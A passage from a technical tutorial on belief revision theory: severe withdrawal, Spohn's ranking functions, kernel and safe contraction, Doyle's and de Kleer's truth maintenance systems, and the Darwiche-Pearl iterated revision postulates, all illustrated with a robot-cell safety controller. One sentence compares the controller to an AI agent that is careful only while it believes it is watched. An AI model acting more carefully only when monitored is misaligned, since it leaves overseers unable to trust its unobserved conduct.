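q ∈ K ÷ p if and only if q ∈ K and either p < q or p ∈ Cn(∅)

In severe withdrawal, the agent keeps only the beliefs that are strictly more entrenched than p. In the robot cell, these are the beliefs above strength 2, namely R, both rules and their consequences. "If E, then W" follows from W, which has strength 2, but not from R and the rules, so its strength is only 2 and the controller drops it. After the guard's report, the controller adds E and derives M, but it holds no belief about the sensor either way. Severe withdrawal therefore gives the same result for a closed belief set that the previous section obtained by contracting a belief base.

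Rott proved that AGM contraction and severe withdrawal give the same result for a single revision. Among the operations that produce the same revisions, AGM contraction keeps the most beliefs. Severe withdrawal keeps much less, though not the least possible. Rott and Pagnucco describe an "iron-fisted" operation that keeps only consequences of the belief the agent is giving up, but they reject it as counterintuitive.

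The simplicity of severe withdrawal comes with a drawback called expulsiveness. Given any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without also losing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows this for at most one of them. If the belief about Shakespeare is more entrenched, giving it up also removes the belief about the car. Rott and Pagnucco accept this as a "bitter pill".

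Under the AGM rule, a designer could keep S, the belief about the robot's service date, by making "E or S" more entrenched than E. This does not work under severe withdrawal, which compares S with E directly and removes S whenever it is no more entrenched than E. Removing more beliefs does not always make a controller more cautious. Suppose a controller weakly believes that the arm's gripper has a crack. Under severe withdrawal, it will give up that belief when it gives up the belief that the cell is empty, and it may then pick up a heavy part once the guard has cleared the cell.

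Fermé, Garapa and Nayak (2024) study "ring withdrawals", which keep no more than AGM contraction and no less than severe withdrawal. They cite Lindström and Rabinowicz's suggestion that a reasonable contraction should fall in that range.

Often, though, the controller can avoid this difficulty by choosing more carefully which belief to give up. If the blurred image makes it doubt the sensor, it can contract by W instead of E. The nearest situations in which W is false are the three at level 2, and the AGM rule adds all three, including the one with a broken sensor in an empty cell. The controller also loses E and M, because E is false in two of those situations and M in one. When the guard later reports an empty cell, W does not return. With these strengths, contracting by W under the AGM rule leaves the same beliefs as severely withdrawing E. This suggests using the ordering to identify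 the belief at fault, then contracting by that belief instead of by the conclusion that failed.

The AGM rule uses the disjunction "E or W", which many languages for databases and ontologies (formal descriptions of the categories in some domain) cannot express. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, in *A Generalisation of AGM Contraction and Revision to Fragments of First-Order Logic*, redefine entrenchment-based contraction for languages that need only contain "and". Their version satisfies every AGM postulate except recovery.

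### Ranking functions

Spheres order situations but do not measure how far apart they are. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn added numbers in the 1980s, in what is now called ranking theory. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, defines a ranking function κ, which gives each claim a degree of disbelief from 0 to infinity. If ⊤ is a logical truth and ⊥ a contradiction, then:

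- κ(⊤) = 0 and κ(⊥) = ∞
- κ(p ∨ q) = min{κ(p), κ(q)}

A claim with rank 0 is one that the agent does not disbelieve. The agent may still have no opinion on it, since p and ¬p can both have rank 0. To believe p is to disbelieve ¬p, so the firmness of a belief is the rank of its negation:

β(p) = κ(¬p)

The agent believes p when β(p) is greater than 0. In the robot cell, we can rank situations by the levels of their spheres. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true. The lowest-ranked situations in which E is false have rank 2, so β(E) = 2, the strength we gave it.

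What ranking theory adds to entrenchment is a way to express how firmly the agent would believe one thing if it learned another. The conditional rank of q given p is

κ(q | p) = κ(p ∧ q) − κ(p)

Spohn uses conditional ranks to say how an agent should respond to evidence about p. He assumes that the evidence does not affect the ranks conditional on p or those conditional on ¬p, and that it leaves p with some firmness x. These assumptions determine the new ranking completely:

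κ′(q) = min{κ(q | p), κ(q | ¬p) + x}

The formula lowers the ranks of all situations in which p is true by the same amount, so that the lowest rank among them is 0. It does the same for the situations in which p is false, then adds x to each of their ranks.

If we substitute ¬p for q, κ(¬p | p) is infinite and κ(¬p | ¬p) is 0, so κ′(¬p) = x. The new firmness of p is then x, as intended. Contracting by a belief p means choosing x = 0. Both p and ¬p then have rank 0, so the agent has no opinion on p. If the agent did not already believe p, contraction changes nothing.

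The table below applies the formula to all sixteen situations. The third column gives the ranks after the controller contracts by E. The last column gives the ranks if a clear camera image instead leads the controller to accept ¬E with firmness 5.

| Situations | Original rank | After contracting by E | After accepting ¬E with firmness 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, R, E and M all true | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| W false; R, E and M true | 2 | 2 | 7 |
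| W and E false, R true | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| R false, E and M true | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| R and E false | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| W and R true, E false | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E true, M false | 4 | 4 | 9 |

After the contraction, the situations with rank 0 are the same three that the sphere model produced, so the controller keeps and drops the same beliefs. The formula also gives new firmness values to the beliefs the controller keeps. The firmness of R falls from 3 to 1, and the firmness of the rule "if W and R, then E" falls from 4 to 2. Once the controller allows that the cell may be occupied, a misread report is only one step less plausible than a broken sensor.

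As the last column shows, the controller now believes with firmness 5 that somebody is in the cell, but with firmness only 1 that the sensor is broken, because the nearest situation in which the sensor works has rank 1. Even a better camera could not make that diagnosis firmer than the gap between the original strengths of R and W. An ordering without numbers would show that a broken sensor is the most plausible explanation, but not that a misread report is almost as plausible. A designer could use the gap to decide whether the controller should order a new sensor or ask for a test first.

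Ranks can also preserve the controller's belief about the service date, S. Suppose the controller regards S as irrelevant to E, so that learning about one would not change the firmness of the other. Then κ(¬E ∧ ¬S) = κ(¬E) + κ(¬S) = 2 + 1 = 3. This is the firmness of "E or S". It is now greater than the firmness of E, so S survives the contraction with its original firmness of 1. The designer only has to declare that the two claims are unrelated, and the firmness of the disjunction follows by addition.

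The formula still satisfies recovery. It leaves the ranks conditional on E unchanged, so given E the controller still trusts the sensor with firmness 2, and it regains W when it regains E. As with the AGM rule, a controller that doubts its sensor should contract by W.

Ranking theory avoids a problem with Bayesian conditioning, which is undefined when an agent learns something to which it gave probability zero. An agent can believe E without any actual doubt and still give ¬E a finite rank, so its revision formula applies if it learns ¬E. The new belief also has finite firmness, so the agent can keep changing its mind as evidence arrives. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, illustrate this with an agent that first learns, with firmness 2, that Tweetie is a bird and concludes that it can fly. The agent then learns, with firmness 1, that Tweetie is a penguin, and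 changes its mind about whether it can fly.

Somebody still has to choose x when the agent accepts new information. Spohn says no single value suits every case, because x describes how reliable a piece of information is. A sharp camera image and a glimpse through a dirty window might both convince the controller that somebody is in the cell, but the camera image should leave it more certain. Contraction doesn't require this choice because x is always 0.

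Spohn takes seriously the complaint that the numbers look arbitrary. A single contraction shows only which of two beliefs is firmer, so it cannot distinguish strengths of 4, 3 and 2 from strengths of 100, 3 and 2. Repeated contractions can, because what an agent gives up the second time depends on the size of the gaps between strengths. Hild and Spohn (2008) prove in *The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* that an agent's pattern of repeated contractions fixes its ranks up to multiplication by a constant. In this respect ranks are like lengths, which we can state in metres or feet. Strengths of 4, 3 and 2 describe the same agent as strengths of 8, 6 and 4, but not the same agent as strengths of 4, 3 and 1.

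This measurement works within one agent. Kern-Isberner and colleagues note that comparing ranks between agents raises the same difficulty as comparing how much two people want something. If two robots share a work cell and each holds a belief with firmness 3, the theory doesn't imply that those beliefs are equally firm. The robots' designers would have to agree on a common scale before using firmness to choose between the beliefs.

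### What firmness means

Theorists have used "entrenchment" in different senses. Gärdenfors introduced it as a measure of how valuable a belief is for planning, inquiry and problem-solving. On this reading, an agent should usually give up a single observation before a law of nature, because the law explains more. Rott and Pagnucco describe entrenchment as reflecting how plausible a belief is, or how hard it is to retract. In the sphere model, a belief is firm when every situation in which it is false is implausible.

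The two readings can conflict, and when people's safety depends on a premise, plausibility is the better guide. W would rank near the top by usefulness, because the controller uses it in almost everything it plans, but it might rank near the bottom by plausibility, because sensors of that model often fail. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but an agent that ranks its beliefs by usefulness will keep W because so many of its plans depend on it, and will look for faults elsewhere while the sensor stays broken.

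Even on the second reading, firmness differs from probability when beliefs are combined. If W and R are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, "W and R" has a probability of about 0.90, but its firmness is that of its weaker part. Twenty independent premises with a probability of 0.95 each have a probability of only about 0.36 of all being true, but if each has firmness 3, so does their conjunction. A controller needs probabilities to estimate the chance of hitting someone, because if it used firmness, it would treat a conclusion that needs twenty premises as no riskier than a conclusion that needs one.

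An agent also cannot simply define belief as probability above a threshold and then apply the theory. With a threshold of 0.93, the controller would believe W and believe R but not their conjunction, so its beliefs would not be closed under logical consequence. Kern-Isberner and colleagues point out that ranks do not have this problem. If an agent believes p only when β(p) exceeds some threshold z, its beliefs will be consistent and closed for any z it chooses. A designer can use such a threshold as a safeguard. In the original example, a controller that required M to have a firmness above 2 before moving at full speed would have stayed below full speed even before the camera saw anyone.

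Beliefs with the same probability can differ in entrenchment. Gärdenfors considers an agent that accepts all its beliefs as facts, with maximal probability, but still regards some as more important than others. The ordering describes which beliefs the agent would give up if it had to, even though it currently doubts none of them.

The ordering should also not depend on what anybody wants to be true, but the five conditions cannot ensure this. As Pollock and Gillies observed, an ordering could reflect personal preferences. Suppose the factory loses money whenever the arm slows down, and someone therefore enters M, "moving at full speed is safe", as a belief in its own right with strength 5. When the camera shows a person in the cell, the controller gives up E and W. But "E or M" now has strength 5, so the controller keeps M and the arm stays at full speed. The controller still satisfies all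 five conditions on entrenchment and all eight postulates of contraction.

Designers should not use this ordering to rank rules of conduct. The mistake is tempting because the mathematics of contraction grew partly out of work by Alchourrón and Makinson on changes in legal codes, and people rank norms by importance. But a norm such as "never run at full speed with somebody in the cell" governs what the controller does, and no camera image can show it to be false. Its priority should affect which action the controller chooses, but not what it believes about the cell.

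Suppose a designer enters a safety norm among the controller's beliefs as "if the arm is at full speed, the cell is empty", and gives it strength 9 because nothing matters more. The controller also believes, with strength 5, that the arm is at full speed. Then the camera shows a person in the cell. The controller must accept the image, so it has to give up either the norm or its belief about the arm's speed. It keeps the norm, which is more firmly held, and concludes that the arm is not at full speed. It therefore has no reason to slow the arm down.

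## Keeping track of reasons

An entrenchment ordering helps a controller decide which premise to give up, but it doesn't record what the controller concluded from that premise. In the robot cell, whether the controller gave up M, "moving at full speed is safe", depended entirely on M's strength. An agent that stores which beliefs support which others depends less on someone having chosen the right strengths.

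### Kernels and incisions

Sven Ove Hansson's kernel contraction (1994) works on a belief base and starts from the arguments for the belief that has to go. A kernel for p is a set of beliefs from the base that implies p, while no smaller part of it does. In the robot cell, E ("the cell is empty") has one kernel:

{W, R, (W ∧ R) → E}

W is the belief that the presence sensor works, and R is the belief that it reported an empty cell. "If E, then M" is not a member, because it does not help imply E.

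The agent then applies an incision function, written σ, which selects at least one belief from every kernel. It deletes whatever the function selects. If Ker(A, p) is the collection of kernels for p in a base A, and \ means "without", then

A ÷ p = A \ σ(Ker(A, p))

Once every kernel for p has lost a member, nothing left in the base implies p. With the strengths from the previous section (2 for W, 3 for R and 4 for the rule), a controller that cuts the weakest member deletes W. It needs no separate instruction about M, because the only kernel for M consists of the kernel for E plus "if E, then M", and deleting W breaks that kernel too.

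The members of a kernel are what Shapiro called the "possible culprits". Partial meet contraction makes the same choice by listing what could stay. The three ways of cutting one belief from this kernel correspond to the three remainders of the robot's base. An engineer will probably find the kernel easier to check, since it is an argument with its premises. But this advantage holds only for a base. A closed belief set contains E itself, so {E} is a kernel for E, and so is {E ∨ q, E ∨ ¬q}, where q is the claim that it is raining.

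With a belief base, the controller can also delete one belief and stop, whereas the same policy on a closed belief set gave it unfounded beliefs about the weather. Picking one maximal consistent subset is much less work than keeping only what follows from all of them, and *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1990) reports a proof by Bernhard Nebel that an agent with a finite base is just as rational either way.

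### Beliefs that played no part

Suppose the cell also has a light curtain, a row of beams across the gate, and that the sensor and the curtain send their signals through the same cable. Leaving out the reports themselves, the base contains:

- P: the cable is intact.
- W: the presence sensor works.
- L: the light curtain works.
- If P and W, then E.
- If P and L, then E.

E now has two kernels, one that relies on the sensor and one that relies on the light curtain. P belongs to both, so deleting P is enough to remove E. But an incision function may select P from the sensor's kernel and L from the curtain's. The controller then gives up L as well, even though there is no reason to doubt the light curtain and keeping L without P would not have restored E.

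The core-retainment postulate allows this mistake. For bases, it lets an agent drop q when giving up p if some subset of the base does not imply p but would with q added. The subset containing P and the curtain's rule meets this condition for L. The relevance postulate is stricter because the subset must also include everything the agent kept. The controller kept W and both rules. Adding L to these does not yield E, and if the subset also includes P, it already implies E without L. Relevance therefore requires the controller to keep L.

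Hansson proved that the kernel contractions on a base are exactly the operations that satisfy core-retainment, success, inclusion and uniformity. Partial meet contractions satisfy relevance, which is stricter than core-retainment, so they are all kernel contractions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some kernel contractions are not partial meet contractions.

Both postulates require the agent to keep any belief that belongs to no kernel, however weakly it holds that belief. A controller that contracts its base under either postulate will therefore keep its belief about the date of the arm's last service when somebody walks in, which it gave up under the ordering in the previous section.

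### What "safe" means in safe contraction

Alchourrón and Makinson published a forerunner of this method, called safe contraction, in the mid-1980s. It uses an ordering of beliefs without cycles, in which beliefs the agent would rather give up are lower. A belief is safe with respect to p if every kernel for p that contains it also contains something lower. The agent keeps the beliefs that follow from the safe ones.

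In the robot cell, W is the lowest member of the only kernel for E, so R and the rule are safe and W is not. If neither W nor R ranked below the other, and both ranked below the rule, neither would be safe and the controller would drop both. Hansson's incision functions are more general because they can select any member of a kernel.

Here, a "safe" belief is one that is safe from deletion, whether or not it is dangerous to act on. Suppose somebody enters M, "moving at full speed is safe", in the base as a belief in its own right. M belongs to no kernel for E, so it is safe with respect to E. It remains safe in this sense when the camera shows a person in the cell, although acting on it could kill someone.

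### Doyle's truth maintenance system

In kernel contraction, the agent must work out which parts of its base imply the belief it is giving up. A truth maintenance system instead records each argument when the program makes it. Almeida and Casals regard these systems as perhaps the most direct link between early programming practice and AGM theory, because they anticipated both kernel contraction and belief bases.

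The truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle published in 1979 works alongside a problem solver, the part of the program that draws inferences. The problem solver passes each inference to the system, which treats sentences as symbols without internal structure and works out which ones to believe. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes its main parts. Every belief has a node, which can have several justifications. A node is "in" if the program believes it and "out" if the program does not, which is different from believing its negation. Each justification contains two lists of nodes, an inlist and an outlist, and is valid when every node on its inlist is in and every node on its outlist is out. A node is in when it has a valid justification.

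The outlist lets the program hold a belief by default. It can believe that the sensor works for as long as it has no reason to believe that the sensor is faulty. The robot cell needs these justifications:

| Node | Inlist | Outlist |
|---|---|---|
| W: the sensor works | empty | sensor fault |
| R: the sensor reported an empty cell | empty | reading error |
| E: the cell is empty | W, R | empty |
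| M: full speed is safe | E | empty |

Nothing supports "sensor fault" or "reading error", so both are out. W and R are therefore in, and so are E and M.

Now a technician finds that the sensor's cable has been cut. The problem solver gives "sensor fault" a justification with two empty lists, which is always valid, so the node comes in. This makes W's justification invalid, and W goes out. The program then withdraws every node whose current support depends on W, here E and M, and looks for another valid justification for each. It finds none, so both stay out. If an independent light curtain had given E another justification, E and M would have come back in.

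The search for other support must exclude circular justifications. Suppose the controller writes "cell empty" in the shift log whenever it believes E, and later reads the log as evidence for E. After W goes out, E and the log entry still support each other. Doyle's system requires well-founded support, which means that no belief can depend on itself through a chain of justifications, so E and the log entry both go out.

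The program uses dependency-directed backtracking to decide which belief is at fault. Suppose the cable is intact, but the camera shows a person. Let C be the belief that somebody is in the cell, which the program holds unless it has reason to believe the camera is faulty. A contradiction node has E and C on its inlist, so it comes in. The program then takes four steps.

1. It traces the current justifications back from the contradiction to the assumptions behind it. An assumption here is a node whose current justification has something on its outlist. The trace finds W, R and C.
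2. It picks one of them as the culprit, for example W.
3. It takes a node from the culprit's outlist, here "sensor fault", and gives it a new justification. The inlist of this justification contains the culprit's own inlist, which is empty for W, and the remaining assumptions, R and C.
4. It relabels the nodes. "Sensor fault" comes in, W, E and M go out, and the contradiction goes out with them.

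The controller now believes that the sensor is faulty because the sensor reported an empty cell while somebody was in it. If a technician later shows that the camera image was a compression error, "camera fault" comes in and C goes out. "Sensor fault" then loses its only justification, which includes C, so W, E and M return. Chopra and colleagues wanted beliefs to return in just this situation.

Tracing the contradiction also saves work. A simpler program undoes its most recent assumption, whether or not that assumption contributed to the contradiction. De Kleer compares the methods on a small puzzle with three variables, each 0 or 1. Trying every combination takes 24 slow computations, and undoing the most recent assumption takes 14. Eight of those 14 are easy to avoid, for example by going back to an assumption that helped cause the contradiction or by storing results for reuse.

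Step 2 still needs an ordering, because the trace does not rank W, R and C. Since the trace includes C, the program, unlike a standard AGM agent, could also conclude that the camera was wrong.

De Kleer lists several practical faults in Doyle's system. Resolving one contradiction often creates others, and a node may switch between in and out many times before the program finishes. Some circular arrangements of outlists can keep it running for ever. A controller that starts the arm when M is in should therefore wait until the relabelling has ended. The system also holds only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. While it treats the sensor as faulty, it cannot work out what would follow if the controller had misread the report instead, though an engineer would want to compare both explanations.

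### Labels that list every set of assumptions

De Kleer's alternative, the assumption-based truth maintenance system, stores for every conclusion the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. He calls such a set an environment and the collection of them the conclusion's label. A label must meet four conditions:

- Soundness: the conclusion follows from every environment in the label.
- Consistency: no environment in the label leads to a contradiction.
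- Completeness: every consistent set of assumptions that yields the conclusion contains an environment in the label.
- Minimality: no environment in the label contains another.

Suppose E follows from W and R together, and separately from L, the belief that an independent light curtain works. The label of E is then {{W, R}, {L}}. An environment is much like a kernel without its rules, because the system treats the rules as fixed. The controller would therefore be unable to blame a faulty rule, as in the cell with a blind corner. To avoid this, de Kleer attaches an extra assumption to any inference that might be wrong. If the designer adds B, "the cell has no blind corner", to the inference from W and R, the environment {W, R} becomes {W, R, B} and the controller can trace the error to the blind corner.

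To compute a label, the system takes one environment from each premise, merges them, and repeats this for every combination. It then discards any result that is contradictory or contains another result. In one of de Kleer's examples, with the assumptions renamed 1 to 5, the equation x + y = 1 has the label {{1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}} and x = 1 has the label {{1, 3}, {4, 5}}. The program already knows that assumptions 1, 2 and 5 contradict one another. The two equations imply y = 0, and merging their environments gives four sets:

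- {1, 2, 3} stays.
- {1, 2, 4, 5} goes, because it contains the contradictory set {1, 2, 5}.
- {1, 2, 3, 4} goes, because it contains {1, 2, 3}.
- {2, 3, 4, 5} stays.

A contradictory set such as {1, 2, 5} is called a nogood. When the program finds one, it removes every environment that contains it but keeps the individual assumptions. In the original robot cell without a curtain, the camera image makes {W, R, C} a nogood. The controller can then compare three consistent pairs of assumptions. If it keeps R and C, it attributes the contradiction to the sensor. If it keeps W and C, it attributes it to its reading of the report, and if it keeps W and R, to the camera. M follows only from W and R, so full speed is safe only if the camera is wrong. A cautious controller could require M to follow from every pair before it runs the arm fast, and it would slow down before anyone had diagnosed the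 fault.

De Kleer developed the idea partly through LOCAL, a program for finding faults in electronic circuits. It assumed that each component worked and predicted the readings. When a prediction failed, at least one of the components it depended on had to be faulty. The best next measurement would reveal the most about the assumptions still in doubt. A robot controller could use its labels in the same way to decide whether to test the sensor or the camera.

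Twenty assumptions allow about a million combinations, and each extra assumption doubles the number. But De Kleer considered his method practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions, because most problems require the program to examine only a small part of the combinations.

### Whether a belief may outlive its reason

After the cable is cut, Doyle's system gives up E because E has lost its support. An AGM controller may keep believing E because nothing contradicts it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described the disagreement behind these two results in *Change in View* (1986). Under a foundations theory, an agent should give up a belief once it no longer has a reason to hold it, while under a coherence theory, the agent may keep the belief until it has a reason to give it up.

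Doyle uses Harman's terms to classify AGM as a coherence theory and most methods in artificial intelligence as foundational. Under AGM, the controller can give up E directly, as long as it adjusts its other beliefs to keep the whole set consistent and closed. A foundational system can directly change only the beliefs in its finite base, so it can remove E only by giving up W, R or the rule.

Harman defended the coherence theory as an account of how people should reason. People usually remember a conclusion long after forgetting the evidence for it. A foundations theory would require them to give up most of what they believe, including facts they learned at school from a teacher or book they can't recall. Storing every reason would also clutter their limited memory.

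Harman discussed experiments in which psychologists gave people false test results and later told them the results were invented. Many participants went on believing what the results had suggested about their abilities. According to a foundations theory, they should have given up those beliefs. Harman thought the participants could reasonably keep the beliefs if they no longer realised that they had based them on the test.

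But Harman also held that people should give up a belief when they positively believe that their reasons for it are no good. In the case of the cut cable, any agent that remembers that E rested on the sensor should therefore give up E. The disagreement is then only about beliefs whose reasons the agent has lost. Harman's argument from limited memory is much weaker for a controller that can keep a complete record of its inferences, and some memory systems built for AI agents in 2026 have revived such records. The argument still has some force for an agent that runs for months and stores only summaries of its work.

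Gärdenfors also favoured the coherence theory, partly because keeping track of reasons is demanding. He argued that entrenchment can represent much of what a record of reasons contains. For example, under the contraction rule in the previous section, when the controller gives up W, it keeps E only if "W or E" is more entrenched than W. A designer can therefore make E depend on the sensor by making "W or E" exactly as entrenched as W, or independent of the sensor by making "W or E" more entrenched than W.

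This answers the charge that an AGM agent cannot represent dependence at all. But a designer has to know which beliefs depend on which others before writing such an ordering. Each new argument may also change many entries in the ordering, whereas an agent that keeps a record of its reasons only has to add one justification. Doyle also objects that most knowledge in AI systems is too incomplete and ambiguous to supply a complete ordering of all propositions.

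AGM belief sets are also a poor model of coherentism. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they hardly mean this to apply to beliefs that merely follow logically from others. Someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France also believes that either Paris or Rome is, but only because they believe that Paris is. The second belief gives them no further reason for the first. A controller that keeps E after its sensor fails has therefore only failed to detect that E has lost its support, without weighing how well E fits with its other beliefs.

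Neither theory always leads to safer behaviour. When the sensor fails, a foundations theory requires the controller to give up the belief that full speed is safe, while a coherence theory allows it to keep that belief. But if the controller loses its reason for a cautious belief, the foundations theory requires it to give up that belief too, and the coherence theory can then be safer.

### One support or two

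Let V be the belief that the arm has to move slowly today, and let A be the belief that a trainee is working beside the cell. The controller holds V because it believes A and "if A, then V". At noon the supervisor reports that the trainee has gone home. This refutes A and breaks the only kernel for V, so the controller gives up V. The report doesn't show that full speed is safe, but if the controller is programmed to run the arm fast unless it believes V, the arm speeds up.

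An AI agent that is careful only because it believes somebody is monitoring it is in the same position. Once it learns that nobody is, it no longer has a reason to be careful, even if its actions are as dangerous as before.

Now suppose the controller also believes B, that the arm's brake is worn, and "if B, then V". The label of V is {{A}, {B}}. When the supervisor refutes A, the environment {B} remains, so the controller keeps V and the arm stays slow. It gives up V only if somebody also refutes B, for example by inspecting the brake.

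This result requires the agent to keep its two supports separate. If it relies only on the ordering of situations from the previous section, where the strongest false belief sets a situation's level, it may lose both. Give A strength 2 and both rules strength 4, then refute A:

| Supports for V | With a record or a belief base | With the ordering alone |
|---|---|---|
| A only | V goes | V goes |
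| A, and B with strength 3 | V stays | V stays |
| A, and B with strength 2 | V stays | V goes |
| A, and B with strength 1 | V stays | V goes |

In the last two rows, the situations in which the trainee has gone are both at level 2, whether the brake is sound or worn. A controller that accepts that the trainee has gone must therefore treat both as possible. It gives up its belief about the brake, and V with it, although the supervisor said nothing about the brake. As with the service date, a designer who uses ranking functions can prevent this by declaring the trainee and the brake independent. With a record or a base, the controller keeps B without that declaration because B played no part in supporting A.

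Two justifications for a belief may depend on the same assumption, so counting justifications can overstate the belief's support. Suppose the controller learned about the trainee from the staff roster, and a notice at the gate also says "run slowly", but a clerk copied it from the same roster. Let D be the assumption that the roster is correct. Both arguments for V depend on D, so the label of V is {{D}}, and refuting D removes V.

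The label provides a simple test. Refuting an assumption removes the environments that contain it, so V survives if at least one environment does not contain it. If V has any support at all, and refuting one assumption leaves the others in place, V survives every single refutation exactly when no assumption belongs to all its environments:

⋂ L(V) = ∅

where L(V) is the label of V. In de Kleer's example, y = 0 has the environments {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. It has two supports, but refuting assumption 2 or assumption 3 would remove both. More generally, the smallest number of refutations that can remove a conclusion is the size of the smallest set that contains a member of every environment. For the trainee and the brake, that number is two.

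An engineer could also refute V itself by showing that full speed is safe today. The controller would then have to cut every kernel for V by giving up either A or "if A, then V", and either B or "if B, then V". Extra support therefore protects V when one of its premises fails, but it gives the controller more to correct if V is wrong.

It makes sense for a designer to give a cautious conclusion several independent supports, but to make a permission depend on several premises at once. If the sensor or the curtain alone is enough to establish M, the controller can keep running the arm fast after one device fails. If the only argument for M requires both devices to work, the controller has to give up M as soon as either one fails.

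The designer can also protect V with Doyle's outlists, by giving it a justification with an empty inlist and M on the outlist. The controller then believes that the arm has to move slowly unless it believes that full speed is safe, and V no longer depends on the trainee or the worn brake. If the camera image or a cut cable makes the controller give up M, it believes V. The weak point is now M, because anyone who enters M without a reason also invalidates this justification for V.

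## How the ordering should change after each refutation

An agent that works for months will find many of its premises refuted, and each time it needs an ordering to decide what to give up. The AGM postulates don't provide a new ordering after the first refutation, because they govern a step from one belief set to another, and a belief set contains no ordering. Once the controller of the robot cell has given up W, the belief that its sensor works, the theory determines what the controller now believes but not which belief it should give up at the next refutation.

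Friedman and Halpern make this point in *Belief Revision: A Critique*. In models such as Grove's spheres, each belief set has its own ordering, and no postulate connects one belief set's ordering with another's. A controller that trusts its sensor more than its reading of the reports could reverse that ranking after learning that a lamp had failed, without violating any postulate. They write that because the operation returns only a belief set, it "does not support iterated revision", meaning revision repeated over a series of reports.

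Keeping the old strengths does not always work, because evidence can change how firmly an agent should hold a belief without changing what it believes. Friedman and Halpern give an example that fits the robot cell. Suppose the controller believes with firmness 1 that the sensor works (W), and with firmness 2 that the sensor reported an empty cell (R). If it learns that W and R are not both true, it gives up W. But suppose a technician first tests the sensor and finds that it works. The controller already believed W, so its belief set stays the same, but it should now hold W more firmly than R. If it then learns that W and R are not both true, it should give up R.

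The agent therefore needs an ordering policy, a rule that takes the old ordering and the new information and returns a new ordering.

### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

*On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (Darwiche and Pearl, 1997) argued that the AGM postulates permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and added four more postulates. Let Ψ be the agent's whole belief state, including its ordering, and B(Ψ) its belief set. The agent learns p, then q.

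- If q implies p, then B(Ψ ∗ p ∗ q) = B(Ψ ∗ q). A more specific report makes the earlier one redundant.
- If q implies ¬p, then B(Ψ ∗ p ∗ q) = B(Ψ ∗ q). When two reports contradict each other, the agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had from the second alone.
- If p ∈ B(Ψ ∗ q), then p ∈ B(Ψ ∗ p ∗ q). If q alone would have left the agent believing p, learning p first cannot prevent this.
- If ¬p ∉ B(Ψ ∗ q), then ¬p ∉ B(Ψ ∗ p ∗ q). Learning p first cannot make the agent reject p later.

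Darwiche and Pearl first stated the postulates for belief sets in 1994, and Freund and Lehmann pointed out that the second postulate contradicts AGM in that form. For example, suppose one controller believes that a warning lamp is on and has no opinion about the cell door. Another believes only that the lamp is on if and only if the door is open. After both learn that the door is open, they have the same belief set. Then both learn that the door is shut. The second postulate requires the first controller to believe that the lamp is on and the other to believe that it is off, which is impossible if the belief set alone determines the result. The 1997 version avoids the contradiction by applying to belief states rather than belief sets.

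Each postulate corresponds to a condition on the plausibility ordering. Chopra and colleagues proposed matching conditions for contraction, which *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (Chandler and Booth, 2025) describes as largely uncontroversial.

| Two situations | After learning p | After giving up p |
|---|---|---|
| p is true in both | Their order stays the same | Their order stays the same |
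| p is false in both | Their order stays the same | Their order stays the same |
| The one with p true is more plausible | It stays more plausible | It may lose its lead |
| The one with p false is more plausible | It may lose its lead | It stays more plausible |
| They are equally plausible | The one with p true does not fall behind | The one with p false does not fall behind |

The second postulate is still open to objection. Suppose the controller believes that its sensor works and that the door is shut. A guard reports that the door is open and the sensor is broken, and a camera then shows that the door is shut. Because the camera contradicts part of the guard's report, the postulate requires the controller to discard the whole report and return to the beliefs it would have had from the camera alone. The controller therefore trusts the sensor again, even though the camera image is not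 evidence about the sensor.

Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta's *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision* (1999) offers a policy that can avoid this. The designer fixes a distance between every two situations, and when the agent receives new information, it moves to the situations that fit the information and are closest to its current beliefs. The distance might be the number of basic claims on which two situations differ, as in Mukesh Dalal's operator. The controller then believes "broken, open" after the guard's report and "broken, shut" after the camera's, since that is the nearest situation with a shut door, so it still distrusts the sensor. *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* (Aravanis and colleagues, 2019) proves that Dalal's operator violates the Darwiche-Pearl postulates, but in this case the violation looks like an advantage. A drawback of a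 fixed distance is that past reports matter only through the current belief set, so a sensor that has failed ten times and been repaired ten times is trusted as much as a new one.

### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

The postulates restrict how an agent may reorder situations but leave many policies open. Researchers have mostly studied three. Suppose the agent learns p.

- Natural revision, also called conservative revision, moves the most plausible situations in which p is true to the front and leaves the rest of the ordering alone.
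- Restrained revision does the same, and also splits every remaining tie in favour of the situations in which p is true.
- Lexicographic revision moves every situation in which p is true ahead of every situation in which p is false, and keeps the old order within each group.

A sensor watches the door of the cell and reports that it is shut. The controller ranks "sensor works, door shut" at 0. It ranks "sensor works, door open" at 1, since a working sensor might miss a door that is barely ajar. A broken sensor gives no evidence about the door, so the controller ranks "sensor broken, door shut" and "sensor broken, door open" both at 2. A guard reports that the door is open, and a technician then reports that the sensor is broken.

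| Policy | Ordering after the guard's report, most plausible first | Beliefs after the technician's report |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | works, open; works, shut; broken, shut and broken, open (tied) | Sensor broken, door undecided |
| Restrained | works, open; works, shut; broken, open; broken, shut | Sensor broken, door open |
| Lexicographic | works, open; broken, open; works, shut; broken, shut | Sensor broken, door open |

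Under natural revision, the controller loses the guard's report when the technician reports second, although the technician said nothing about the door. If the technician reports first, the controller keeps the guard's report. Both situations with a broken sensor start on the same level, and *Iterated belief revision: from postulates to abilities*, a 2025 paper, proves that natural and lexicographic revision coincide whenever all the situations that fit the new information share a level. The technician's report therefore moves both situations to the front, and the guard's report then selects "broken, open".

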